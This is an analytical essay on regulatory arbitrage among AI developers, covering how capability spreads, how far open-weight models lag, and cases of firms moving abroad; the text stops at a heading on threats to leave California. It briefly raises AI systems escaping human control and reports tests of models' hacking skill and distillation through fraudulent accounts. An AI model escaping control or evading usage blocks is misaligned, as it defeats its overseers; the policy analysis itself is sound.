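# Regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom among AI developers across jurisdictions

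## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that train large AI models answer to laws that stop at a border, but their staff, money and models can cross it. A jurisdiction is a territory that makes and enforces its own laws, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity is done so that weaker rules apply to it. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article for the United Nations University, Marwala (2026) gives the old example of merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Marwala thinks AI developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may do much the same.

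If enough firms do this, governments may start to compete by loosening their rules. A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers its standards because others do or might, and all end up worse off than under a common standard. Suppose two towns on the same river both want a tannery. The first relaxes its rule on waste, and the second matches it. The tannery then goes where it would have gone anyway, and both towns have dirty water.

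Whether AI regulation will go this way is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how fast AI advances. The slow-progress case is that gradual progress lets each country regulate for itself, learn from experience and do without a binding international regime. The objection is that gradual progress also gives many states and firms time to acquire the same capability, until no single country's rules can constrain them.

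Most of these rules are recent. In 2024 the European Union enacted the AI Act, a single law for all member countries whose requirements for AI systems depend on the risk they pose. In the United States, the main laws on the most capable models come from individual states. According to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both impose transparency and safety obligations on the developers of such models.

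### The slow-progress case

The strongest version of the argument has to draw on several writers. The part about speed is clearest in Matthew Barnett's essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Barnett expects capabilities to grow "continuously and noticeably over years". In those years researchers can demonstrate how particular models fail, the public can grow worried, and regulators can tighten the rules as the evidence comes in. He was arguing against an older picture in which a small team builds a powerful AI in a basement, with no large effects on the world until the last few weeks, so society has nothing to react to. Barnett puts the probability that the United States will adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent.

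Barnett's evidence was that officials were already very active in 2023, when AI had barely affected the economy. The leading example was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which is weaker evidence now because President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The essay also rejects an indefinite worldwide pause but does not argue against treaties as such, so that half of the case has to come from other sources.

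In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that policy should centre on resilience, by which they mean steps taken before harm occurs that limit the damage when it does. They also favour "polycentricity", which means having many regulators, ideally in some competition with one another, rather than one in charge of everything. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The technical knowledge is already widespread, they argue, and the cost of training a leading model is trivial for a state, so nonproliferation would need "unprecedented levels of international coordination". They support more international cooperation, but object to a safety strategy that would fail without it.

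*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two writers, adds a comparison with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Even so, the limits were only somewhat enforceable, and only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

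Together, these arguments make a respectable position. Harms appear in small forms before large ones. Most occur where someone uses a system, and a local court or agency can usually reach that user. Koonin, who is sceptical of almost every plan to control AI development, considers regulating domestic use feasible and already under way. A mistake in one country's law stays in that country, and others can learn from it. Countries also don't have to trust rival states to keep their promises.

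### The objection in numbered steps

The objection starts from the gap between the leading developers and everyone else. A frontier developer trains the most capable models of its time, and a follower reaches the same level months or years later. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. Toner reckons that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A rule about the current frontier therefore applies to a handful of developers, while a rule about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, applies to more developers every year.

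Some followers do not need to train anything, because they can use a model with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and alter it. If the developer later stops offering the model, people who have downloaded it can keep using it.

Slow progress could make these problems worse. If AI advanced very fast, a six-month lead might amount to several generations of models, and a government that controlled the leading developer would control most of what mattered. If AI advances slowly, the same lead matters little because the follower's model is nearly as good. A commenter on the forum post *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* also argues that if AI looks useful early in its development, more actors have a reason to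 join the competition.

The whole objection can then be set out as follows.

1. Slow progress lets more states and firms reach a given capability.
2. Developers can move out of reach of strict rules.
3. Open weights carry capability past any border.
4. Unregulated rivals put pressure on regulated firms.
5. Governments respond by weakening their rules.
6. Therefore only coordinated rules, meaning rules that several jurisdictions adopt and enforce together, can bind developers.

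Premises (1) to (5) are all empirical, and each could be true of some developers or countries and false of others. Some can fail without defeating the whole argument. Premises (2) and (3) describe escape, in which the rule stays in force but the developer or the model is somewhere else, and either premise is enough on its own. Premises (4) and (5) describe erosion, in which developers stay and the rule itself gets weaker. Erosion requires both premises, since pressure on firms matters to the argument only if governments give way to it. Premise (1) makes both escape and erosion more likely, because it gives a developer more places to go and more rivals to fear. But premise (1) may not depend on slow progress. If followers trail by a few months whatever the pace, the objection also applies to national rules under fast progress, though with less force, because more progress then happens in those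 few months.

The two sides disagree less about premise (1) than one might expect. Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries, especially states, "can match frontier capabilities within months", and they use this to argue against nonproliferation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also hold that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They therefore argue for adaptation, which means reducing the harm done when a given capability spreads to a given extent. Toner reaches a similar conclusion and treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as a buffer in which to prepare.

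These writers therefore accept much of the objection's starting point without arriving at (6), which does not follow from (1) to (5) alone. It also requires the assumption that safety depends on binding developers. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, that assumption is open to doubt, since hospitals can patch their software and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA regardless of who trained the model. The assumption is much harder to doubt when the danger lies in the model itself. Toner says that the argument for adaptation does not cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, a problem with which humanity has no experience. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and this is a large part of why they can do without binding rules on who builds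 what. Someone who takes that risk more seriously has more reason to accept (6), even given the same evidence about firms and borders.

Koonin challenges the inference differently, granting that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist" but denying that a treaty would do better. Weights can cross the world in seconds, and from outside, a training run in a rented data centre looks like a weather-forecasting run. States would also have strong military reasons to cheat. If that is right, (6) may still be true in the thin sense that nothing short of coordination could bind developers, but coordination could not bind them either. The word "only" in (6) makes coordination a necessary condition, but people who use the argument to recommend a treaty need it to be sufficient.

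The argument is also ambiguous about how many jurisdictions must coordinate. The most demanding reading requires all states to take part, because a single haven (a jurisdiction that attracts developers or computing with weak rules or weak enforcement) would undermine the other states' rules. This reading is most plausible if premise (3) holds for dangerous capabilities, since one published set of weights can be used worldwide. A narrower reading requires only a few key states, above all the United States and China. Even this would be hard to achieve at present. According to Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home if it chose to, and China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

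On the least demanding reading, national laws need only match. Marwala takes roughly this view, considering a single global regulator unlikely and proposing that countries recognise one another's safety certificates when these meet a shared standard. If matching laws would be enough, the two sides disagree much less. National regulators would still write and enforce the rules, as in the slow-progress case, and the objector would add only that those rules must not diverge too much.

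### Three kinds of race

People who warn of a "race" in AI may mean any of three competitions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Firms race one another for customers and investment, and a firm can go faster by taking less care, for instance by spending fewer weeks testing a model before release. This is the race in premise (4), and it can be intense even within one country with one set of rules. The laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind their opponent were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

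Regulatory competition is the usual term for governments setting rules to attract or keep businesses, and with them jobs, investment and tax revenue. It can raise standards as well as lower them, so a race to the bottom is only one possible outcome. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, studies this competition by treating both countries and companies as strategic actors that use whatever regulatory tools protect their interests.

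States also race for military or economic power. A government in this race relaxes the rules on its own developers to stay ahead of a rival state, even if no company threatens to leave. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, document how US officials talk about this race. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment between humans and AI. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor is misleading because the competition has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals. RAND, the American research organisation, divides national competition into five races: to develop artificial general intelligence, to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem and to manage large-scale AI risk.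 A state that wanted to win the race to manage risk would have reason to strengthen some of its rules.

The distinction matters most for premise (5), because governments could weaken their rules either to keep firms from leaving or to get ahead of a rival power. If they do it to keep firms, proof that firms hardly ever leave would count heavily against the premise, and a common minimum standard among the countries that host developers might be a sufficient remedy. If they do it to get ahead of a rival, the same proof would matter very little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes this second motive as a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that the sacrifice produces no lasting lead and leaves every country more exposed, which would make it a race to the bottom in which countries compete for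 security. A remedy would then have to include the rivals, and would resemble arms control more than a trade standard.

In political argument, commercial and geopolitical motives are hard to distinguish, because companies that want lighter rules for commercial reasons can appeal to competition between countries. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who opposed separate AI laws in each US state, arguing that they would slow the country in its race with China.

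## How AI capability spreads to more firms and states

Both sides accept that AI capability spreads from those who first had it to others, a process called diffusion. Premise (1) of the objection also links the number of capable developers to the pace of progress. Whether that link holds depends on how capability spreads and on what latecomers still lack after acquiring it.

### Why an old capability gets cheaper

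*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates the money spent on training an AI model to the model's performance. For a given budget, performance depends on how many computing operations the chips provide per dollar and how efficiently the training algorithms use them. Both improve over time. The chips used for AI doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given score about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train in 2021.

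Every gain in efficiency has two effects. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given budget can buy, so the leader advances too (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) drew this distinction for training data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied it to computing.

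In one illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X. One round of efficiency gains allows the investor to train such a model, a second allows the company to, and a third allows the individual to. By then, the investor can train far more capable models. AI capabilities can therefore spread to more developers while the largest investors keep a lasting lead.

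In the simple model, budgets stay constant and everybody shares the efficiency gains. In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than others (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million), and they keep many of their discoveries to themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips. These advantages widen the lead, but it narrows when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the best-funded laboratory can gain almost nothing there, while everybody else can still catch up.

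### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and that each year better algorithms cut the cost 3-fold and better hardware cuts it 1.4-fold. Together they cut it 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year, so after t years the cost is $1 billion ÷ 4.2^t. It reaches $10 million, a hundredth of the original, when t = ln 100 ÷ ln 4.2, or about 3.2 years.

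In a hypothetical group of 206 actors, three can spend $1 billion on a training run, another three can spend $600 million, ten $100 million, forty $10 million and 150 only $5 million. In this example, a rule about the capability has to hold for a critical period, perhaps until hospitals and power companies have defences against its misuse. The table shows how many actors can afford the capability at the end of that period if it lasts six months and if it lasts four years.

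| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $10 million | Cost after six months | Actors who can pay | Cost after four years | Actors who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | $690 million | 3 | $51 million | 16 |
| 3.56-fold | 3.6 years | $530 million | 6 | $6.2 million | 56 |
| 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | $488 million | 6 | $3.2 million | 206 |
| 10-fold | 2 years | $316 million | 6 | $100,000 | 206 |

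At the original 4.2-fold rate, the longer period raises the count from six to 206, which is the calculation behind premise (1). The 3.56-fold row uses the two historical rates that Pilz and colleagues report and gives a count of 56 after four years.

Newer language models point to a steeper fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a speculative estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a tenth of the computing used for OpenAI's o1, released only months earlier. In Epoch AI's database, a May 2025 version of R1 has the same overall score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, with about an eighth of the estimated computing. These comparisons make the 10-fold row look realistic, but they do not give an annual rate, since one developer may simply have used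 computing wastefully.

The example's weakness is that it changes the length of the critical period but not the rate at which costs fall. If AI progress slows, the algorithms that make old capabilities cheap will probably improve more slowly too. In the 2.1-fold row, algorithms are assumed to cut costs only 1.5-fold a year, and only 16 actors can pay after four years. In the extreme case, everything runs eight times slower, so the critical period lasts four years instead of six months. The cost at the end is $488 million, the same as after six months at the faster pace, and the same six actors can pay.

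So premise (1) holds only if slow progress lengthens the critical period by more than it slows diffusion. If the period has a fixed length, for example because a parliament takes two years to pass a law whatever happens in AI, the effect runs the other way. After two years, six actors can pay if costs fall 2.1-fold a year, and 16 can pay if they fall 4.2-fold. Slow progress then leaves a regulator with fewer developers to deal with, as the slow-progress case would predict.

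The example also makes catching up look cheaper than it is, because the price of one training run is only part of the cost of having a capability. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

### Learning from the leader

Followers seldom rediscover everything for themselves, because they learn from the leader through published research, staff who change jobs, distillation and sometimes theft. Epoch AI judges these channels by whether they help followers more than leaders. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in computing doesn't shrink.

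Published research spreads ideas and also shows that they work, which may be enough to make rivals put a lot of effort into copying them. A small team of academics with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other companies produced similar models within months.

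Secrecy and training time both slow this channel. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A follower who learned every detail of a model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train one, and the leader, who also reads followers' papers, would move further ahead in that time.

As companies publish less, the movement of staff matters more. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. An engineer who moves can bring practical knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Pay is the main obstacle to this spread. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American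 institutions stay there. It is therefore unclear whether staff movement favours the firms and states that are behind.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps developers that are behind because it transfers skills that the leader paid to develop. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

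Smaller copies perform worse. On the American mathematics competition AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models tend to do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks. A follower still has to build its own system for learning by trial and error, and the leader can block suspicious accounts or keep its best model private. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that urges the United States to crack down on the practice, Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around such blocks. Anthropic competes with these developers, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint.

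Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Good security is the obvious defence. A thief also needs computing power to run the model, and stealing the weights does not teach the thief how to build the next one. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the same access to the model that a thief would gain.

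### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between leaders and followers by how many months earlier the frontier reached the follower's level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

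This result depends heavily on the criterion "not significantly better". If the open model has to score strictly higher than the older leader, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points is also about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some of them were not public. On one, which involves rewriting programs in a different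 programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

Developers can tune models to public tests, which probably explains much of the disagreement over how far open models lag. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Every published estimate of the lag is also too low, because companies do not always release their best models and outsiders cannot test unreleased ones.

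Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so measurements of Chinese models overlap heavily with those of open-weight models. Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and found that the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

In mid-July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied Moonshot's own figures, in which Kimi K3 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

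The British and American testing institutes then tested Kimi K3's hacking skill with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The leaders were still clearly ahead, but Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. That success matters more than the averages to someone defending a small, badly protected network, even though the simulation had no active defenders.

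*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of these skills and found a lag of six to seven months.

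The most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had extended a trend line through one index and projected, not very seriously, that the lag would vanish on 3 December. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had been flat at a little under five months.

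Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage of a score, which is harder to use. Abiri cites a fall from nine to two per cent in 13 months, based on Stanford's 2025 AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3 per cent by October. These figures almost certainly use different scales. A percentage gap also shrinks whenever the leaders approach the top of a test, whether or not the followers have sped up.

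Followers generally reach a given capability level three to eight months after the leaders, depending on the test, and this gap has neither closed nor clearly widened since 2023.

### Who has the computing

Although capability can spread within months, few companies ever lead, mainly because of differences in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying and clever engineering can make up for a tenfold shortage, and suspects that followers' lag behind the leaders has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing has too.

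That difference may be growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic is campaigning for those controls, so these are probably not the most cautious estimates. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap between the two countries may be widening. One piece of evidence on the other side is that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and the model was briefly among the three most used on a large marketplace (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

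Developers need chips to run a model as well as to train it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The shortage is general, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A state that obtained a frontier model would therefore not automatically be able to offer it to millions of people or run large numbers of AI agents.

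Concentrated computing power limits who can lead in AI and who can serve a large market, but it hardly limits who can carry out a single attack, which takes far less computing. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

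The number of followers has still grown quickly. When CAISI tested another Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted an increasing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many of them had taken only six months to reach it. Gul contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of competitive developers in China.

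However, nearly all of these firms are in the United States and China. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-funded, talented companies trying to reach the frontier. The number of states matters separately from the number of firms, because dozens of Chinese developers answer to one government, which could in principle bind them all with one law. The evidence so far suggests that many more firms can build a given capability within a year, while the number of governments that would need to regulate them has grown much less. That number would grow if other countries began to train competitive models or if developers started moving abroad.

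### What kind of slowness helps followers

A chip shortage could slow progress. The leaders could not train much larger models, but they would still own most of the existing chips, and followers could not buy enough to compete. In the worked example, the 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware would shrink or disappear. Experiments would still need a lot of computing, so those with the most of it would go on finding most of the new algorithms. Some capability would still spread, because a shortage gives poorer companies a strong reason to use computing efficiently, and any algorithm they find makes old capabilities cheaper. Still, this kind of slowdown tends to keep capability concentrated, and a handful of governments could regulate most of it.

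Progress could also slow because the research is hard. The leaders would then have plenty of chips but not know how to use them to make further progress, while followers would know what to do because others had already done it. This resembles the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe, and it has happened once on a small scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and scores open and closed models from each era on tests from the same era.

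In the first era, frontier models improved little on GPT-4, mostly because OpenAI was working to make that model cheaper and faster. Open models started far behind. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek had almost caught up with the best closed model, scoring 94.1 points to its 95.5, but OpenAI had already opened a new gap with o1.

In the later eras, however, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of models that carry out long tasks on their own. They caught up this quickly even though OpenAI and Anthropic were by then releasing a new model every 51 days on average. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catching-up time halves with each era, but they have only three observations, and they still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for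 their own work even though Fable 5 scores lower. If followers can catch up this quickly while the frontier is moving fast, diffusion does not depend on slow progress, though a plateau would change how much a lag of a few months matters.

The leaders could also choose to slow down. The essay *America First* points out a tension in what American companies say about China. If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, then slowing the release of those models would slow the Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. American companies might even keep their lead, because they could keep improving unreleased models.

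This would undercut premise (1), since followers would have less to copy. The evidence for it is thin, as the essay concedes, and is mostly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. Chinese developers have also produced techniques that American companies now use. Nobody has measured how much of a typical follower's progress depends on the leader's public models.

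## Moving companies, staff and training runs to another country

According to premise (2) of the objection, developers can move out of reach of strict rules. A company can also move only parts of its business. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to use AI-written misinformation to swing a neighbouring country's election, which the law at home may forbid. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm. The training data come from a country with weak privacy law, the data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum takes the pattern from offshore finance and expects AI companies to copy it.

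The example is hypothetical and concerns the misuse of a fairly ordinary model. Nussbaum accepts that the most effective systems are large and expensive and tend to belong to firms with a lot to lose. A frontier developer has more to move, some of it very heavy.

### What can move and what the law still reaches

A company's legal seat, the country where it is registered, is the easiest part to move. Lawyers can set up a new parent company abroad in weeks or months, although shareholders and tax authorities may slow them down. Moving the seat achieves little by itself, because staff and data centres that stay behind remain under local law, and a rule on selling AI in a country can apply wherever the seller is registered. Even for tax, American law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new foreign parent.

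Moving a few hundred researchers takes months because they need visas, homes and schools for their children, and some will join a local rival instead. Export law can also restrict sharing what they know. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. Government work is another reason to stay, because a company under foreign control cannot normally hold the security clearance needed for classified contracts unless it keeps its foreign owners away from that work.

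Researchers can start and monitor a training run from another continent, so a developer can move the run without moving them. If a data centre abroad has enough spare chips, the developer needs to lease them and copy its data there, which might take days or weeks. Otherwise somebody has to build a data centre. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, as much as 800,000 American homes use on average. Work on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned at 1.2 gigawatts, began in June 2024, and the first buildings were running in September 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips working in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. The most advanced chips also remain subject to American export law after they leave the United States.

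Hosting, which means running the finished model for users, is easy to move. Large developers already rent servers in many countries and can shift hosting in days if there is spare capacity. They gain little by doing so, because users' governments can still regulate what companies offer in their countries.

Investors can send money abroad almost instantly, but governments increasingly check where it goes. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an alert from the American law firm O'Melveny, describes tighter American rules on investing abroad and Chinese efforts to keep strategic technology from leaving China.

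The parts that are hard to move also give other governments influence over a developer that has left. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) argues that controlling one critical input, such as chips or cloud services, is enough for a government to have this influence. Toma puts the American share of frontier AI computing at roughly three-quarters and of Europe's cloud market at around 70 per cent, and says private AI investment is nearly ten times higher in the United States than in the EU. The article gives no sources for these figures. If they are roughly right, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Vienna would still rent American servers and seek money from American funds.

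Washington could use that dependence to enforce a safety rule if it chose to, but most other governments don't have that option. If Brazil or California passed a strict law and a developer left, neither could threaten to cut off the developer's chips.

### Manus leaves China and comes back

Manus, a Chinese start-up, makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek. That summer, according to the law firm O'Melveny, it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China. Chinese companies that want foreign customers or investors have long set up headquarters in Singapore, a practice the law firm Withers calls "Singapore washing". *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes the attraction as the freedom to raise foreign money and find partners abroad.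 AI safety rules do not seem to have played any part.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On paper, both parties were foreign to China. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller's public-facing company was Singaporean. But in January, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check the purchase against laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment (Caixin Global, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, ordered the parties to undo the deal.

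The order is a single sentence and gives no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer why Beijing thought it had jurisdiction. O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no company, perhaps to reach the Chinese business behind the Singaporean registration.

The commission used China's 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment, which let it call in a deal that nobody had notified and gave it wide discretion to prohibit the deal. China could have used its export controls or its rules on data transfers, but neither can reverse a change of ownership. A merger review would have been slow and would have required published reasons and evidence of harm to competition. China had never before used the security review rules to unwind a completed deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was also the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition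 in China's AI sector.

Manus's relocation may have been illegal even without its sale to Meta. In Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*, the lawyer Liu Anbang explains that a company can export technology by transferring staff, sharing code or migrating its business, and that each may require a licence. Another lawyer, Xia Bikang, says that Manus may already have broken the law when it moved its headquarters, and that Meta's purchase merely drew attention to the move. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the official position that companies may operate internationally but must follow the necessary legal procedures.

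*Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by June, early investors including the Chinese internet company Tencent were planning to buy Manus back, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete data that some users had generated since the sale, according to *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (AsiaOne, 2026). In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the foreign venture as a failed attempt to capture opportunities beyond China.

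Beijing intervened in Manus even after the company had moved its headquarters, its core staff and finally its ownership abroad. This is strong evidence that a government can pull a company back if it cares enough. But the authorities took no public action when Manus moved in the summer of 2025. They intervened after an American company had bought the technology, so they might have left alone a developer that moved and stayed independent. They were also protecting a national asset, and a government would have to value safety tests as highly as China valued Manus to use similar powers against a company that left to avoid them.

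The order has probably deterred others. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors who had been counting on Singapore. But if founders respond by setting up their companies abroad from the start, China will have less to pull back.

### Chinese training runs in Southeast Asia

Other Chinese companies have moved only their training runs. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by foreign operators.

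American export controls limited the sale of such chips to China but did not stop companies from renting them elsewhere. A Biden administration rule would have narrowed this gap, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Renting the chips abroad was a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, and it was quick and cheap because others had already built the data centres. The companies kept their staff and legal seats in China, where Chinese AI law still applied to them. Some of the work also stayed there because Chinese data law restricted taking private data out of the country.

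The case shows that a rule that applies only to computing inside one territory is easy to avoid. A country that limited training runs within its borders, but not those its companies ordered abroad, would have the same problem. The case is not evidence that companies move abroad to avoid safety rules, because the motive was to get chips.

### Threats to leave California

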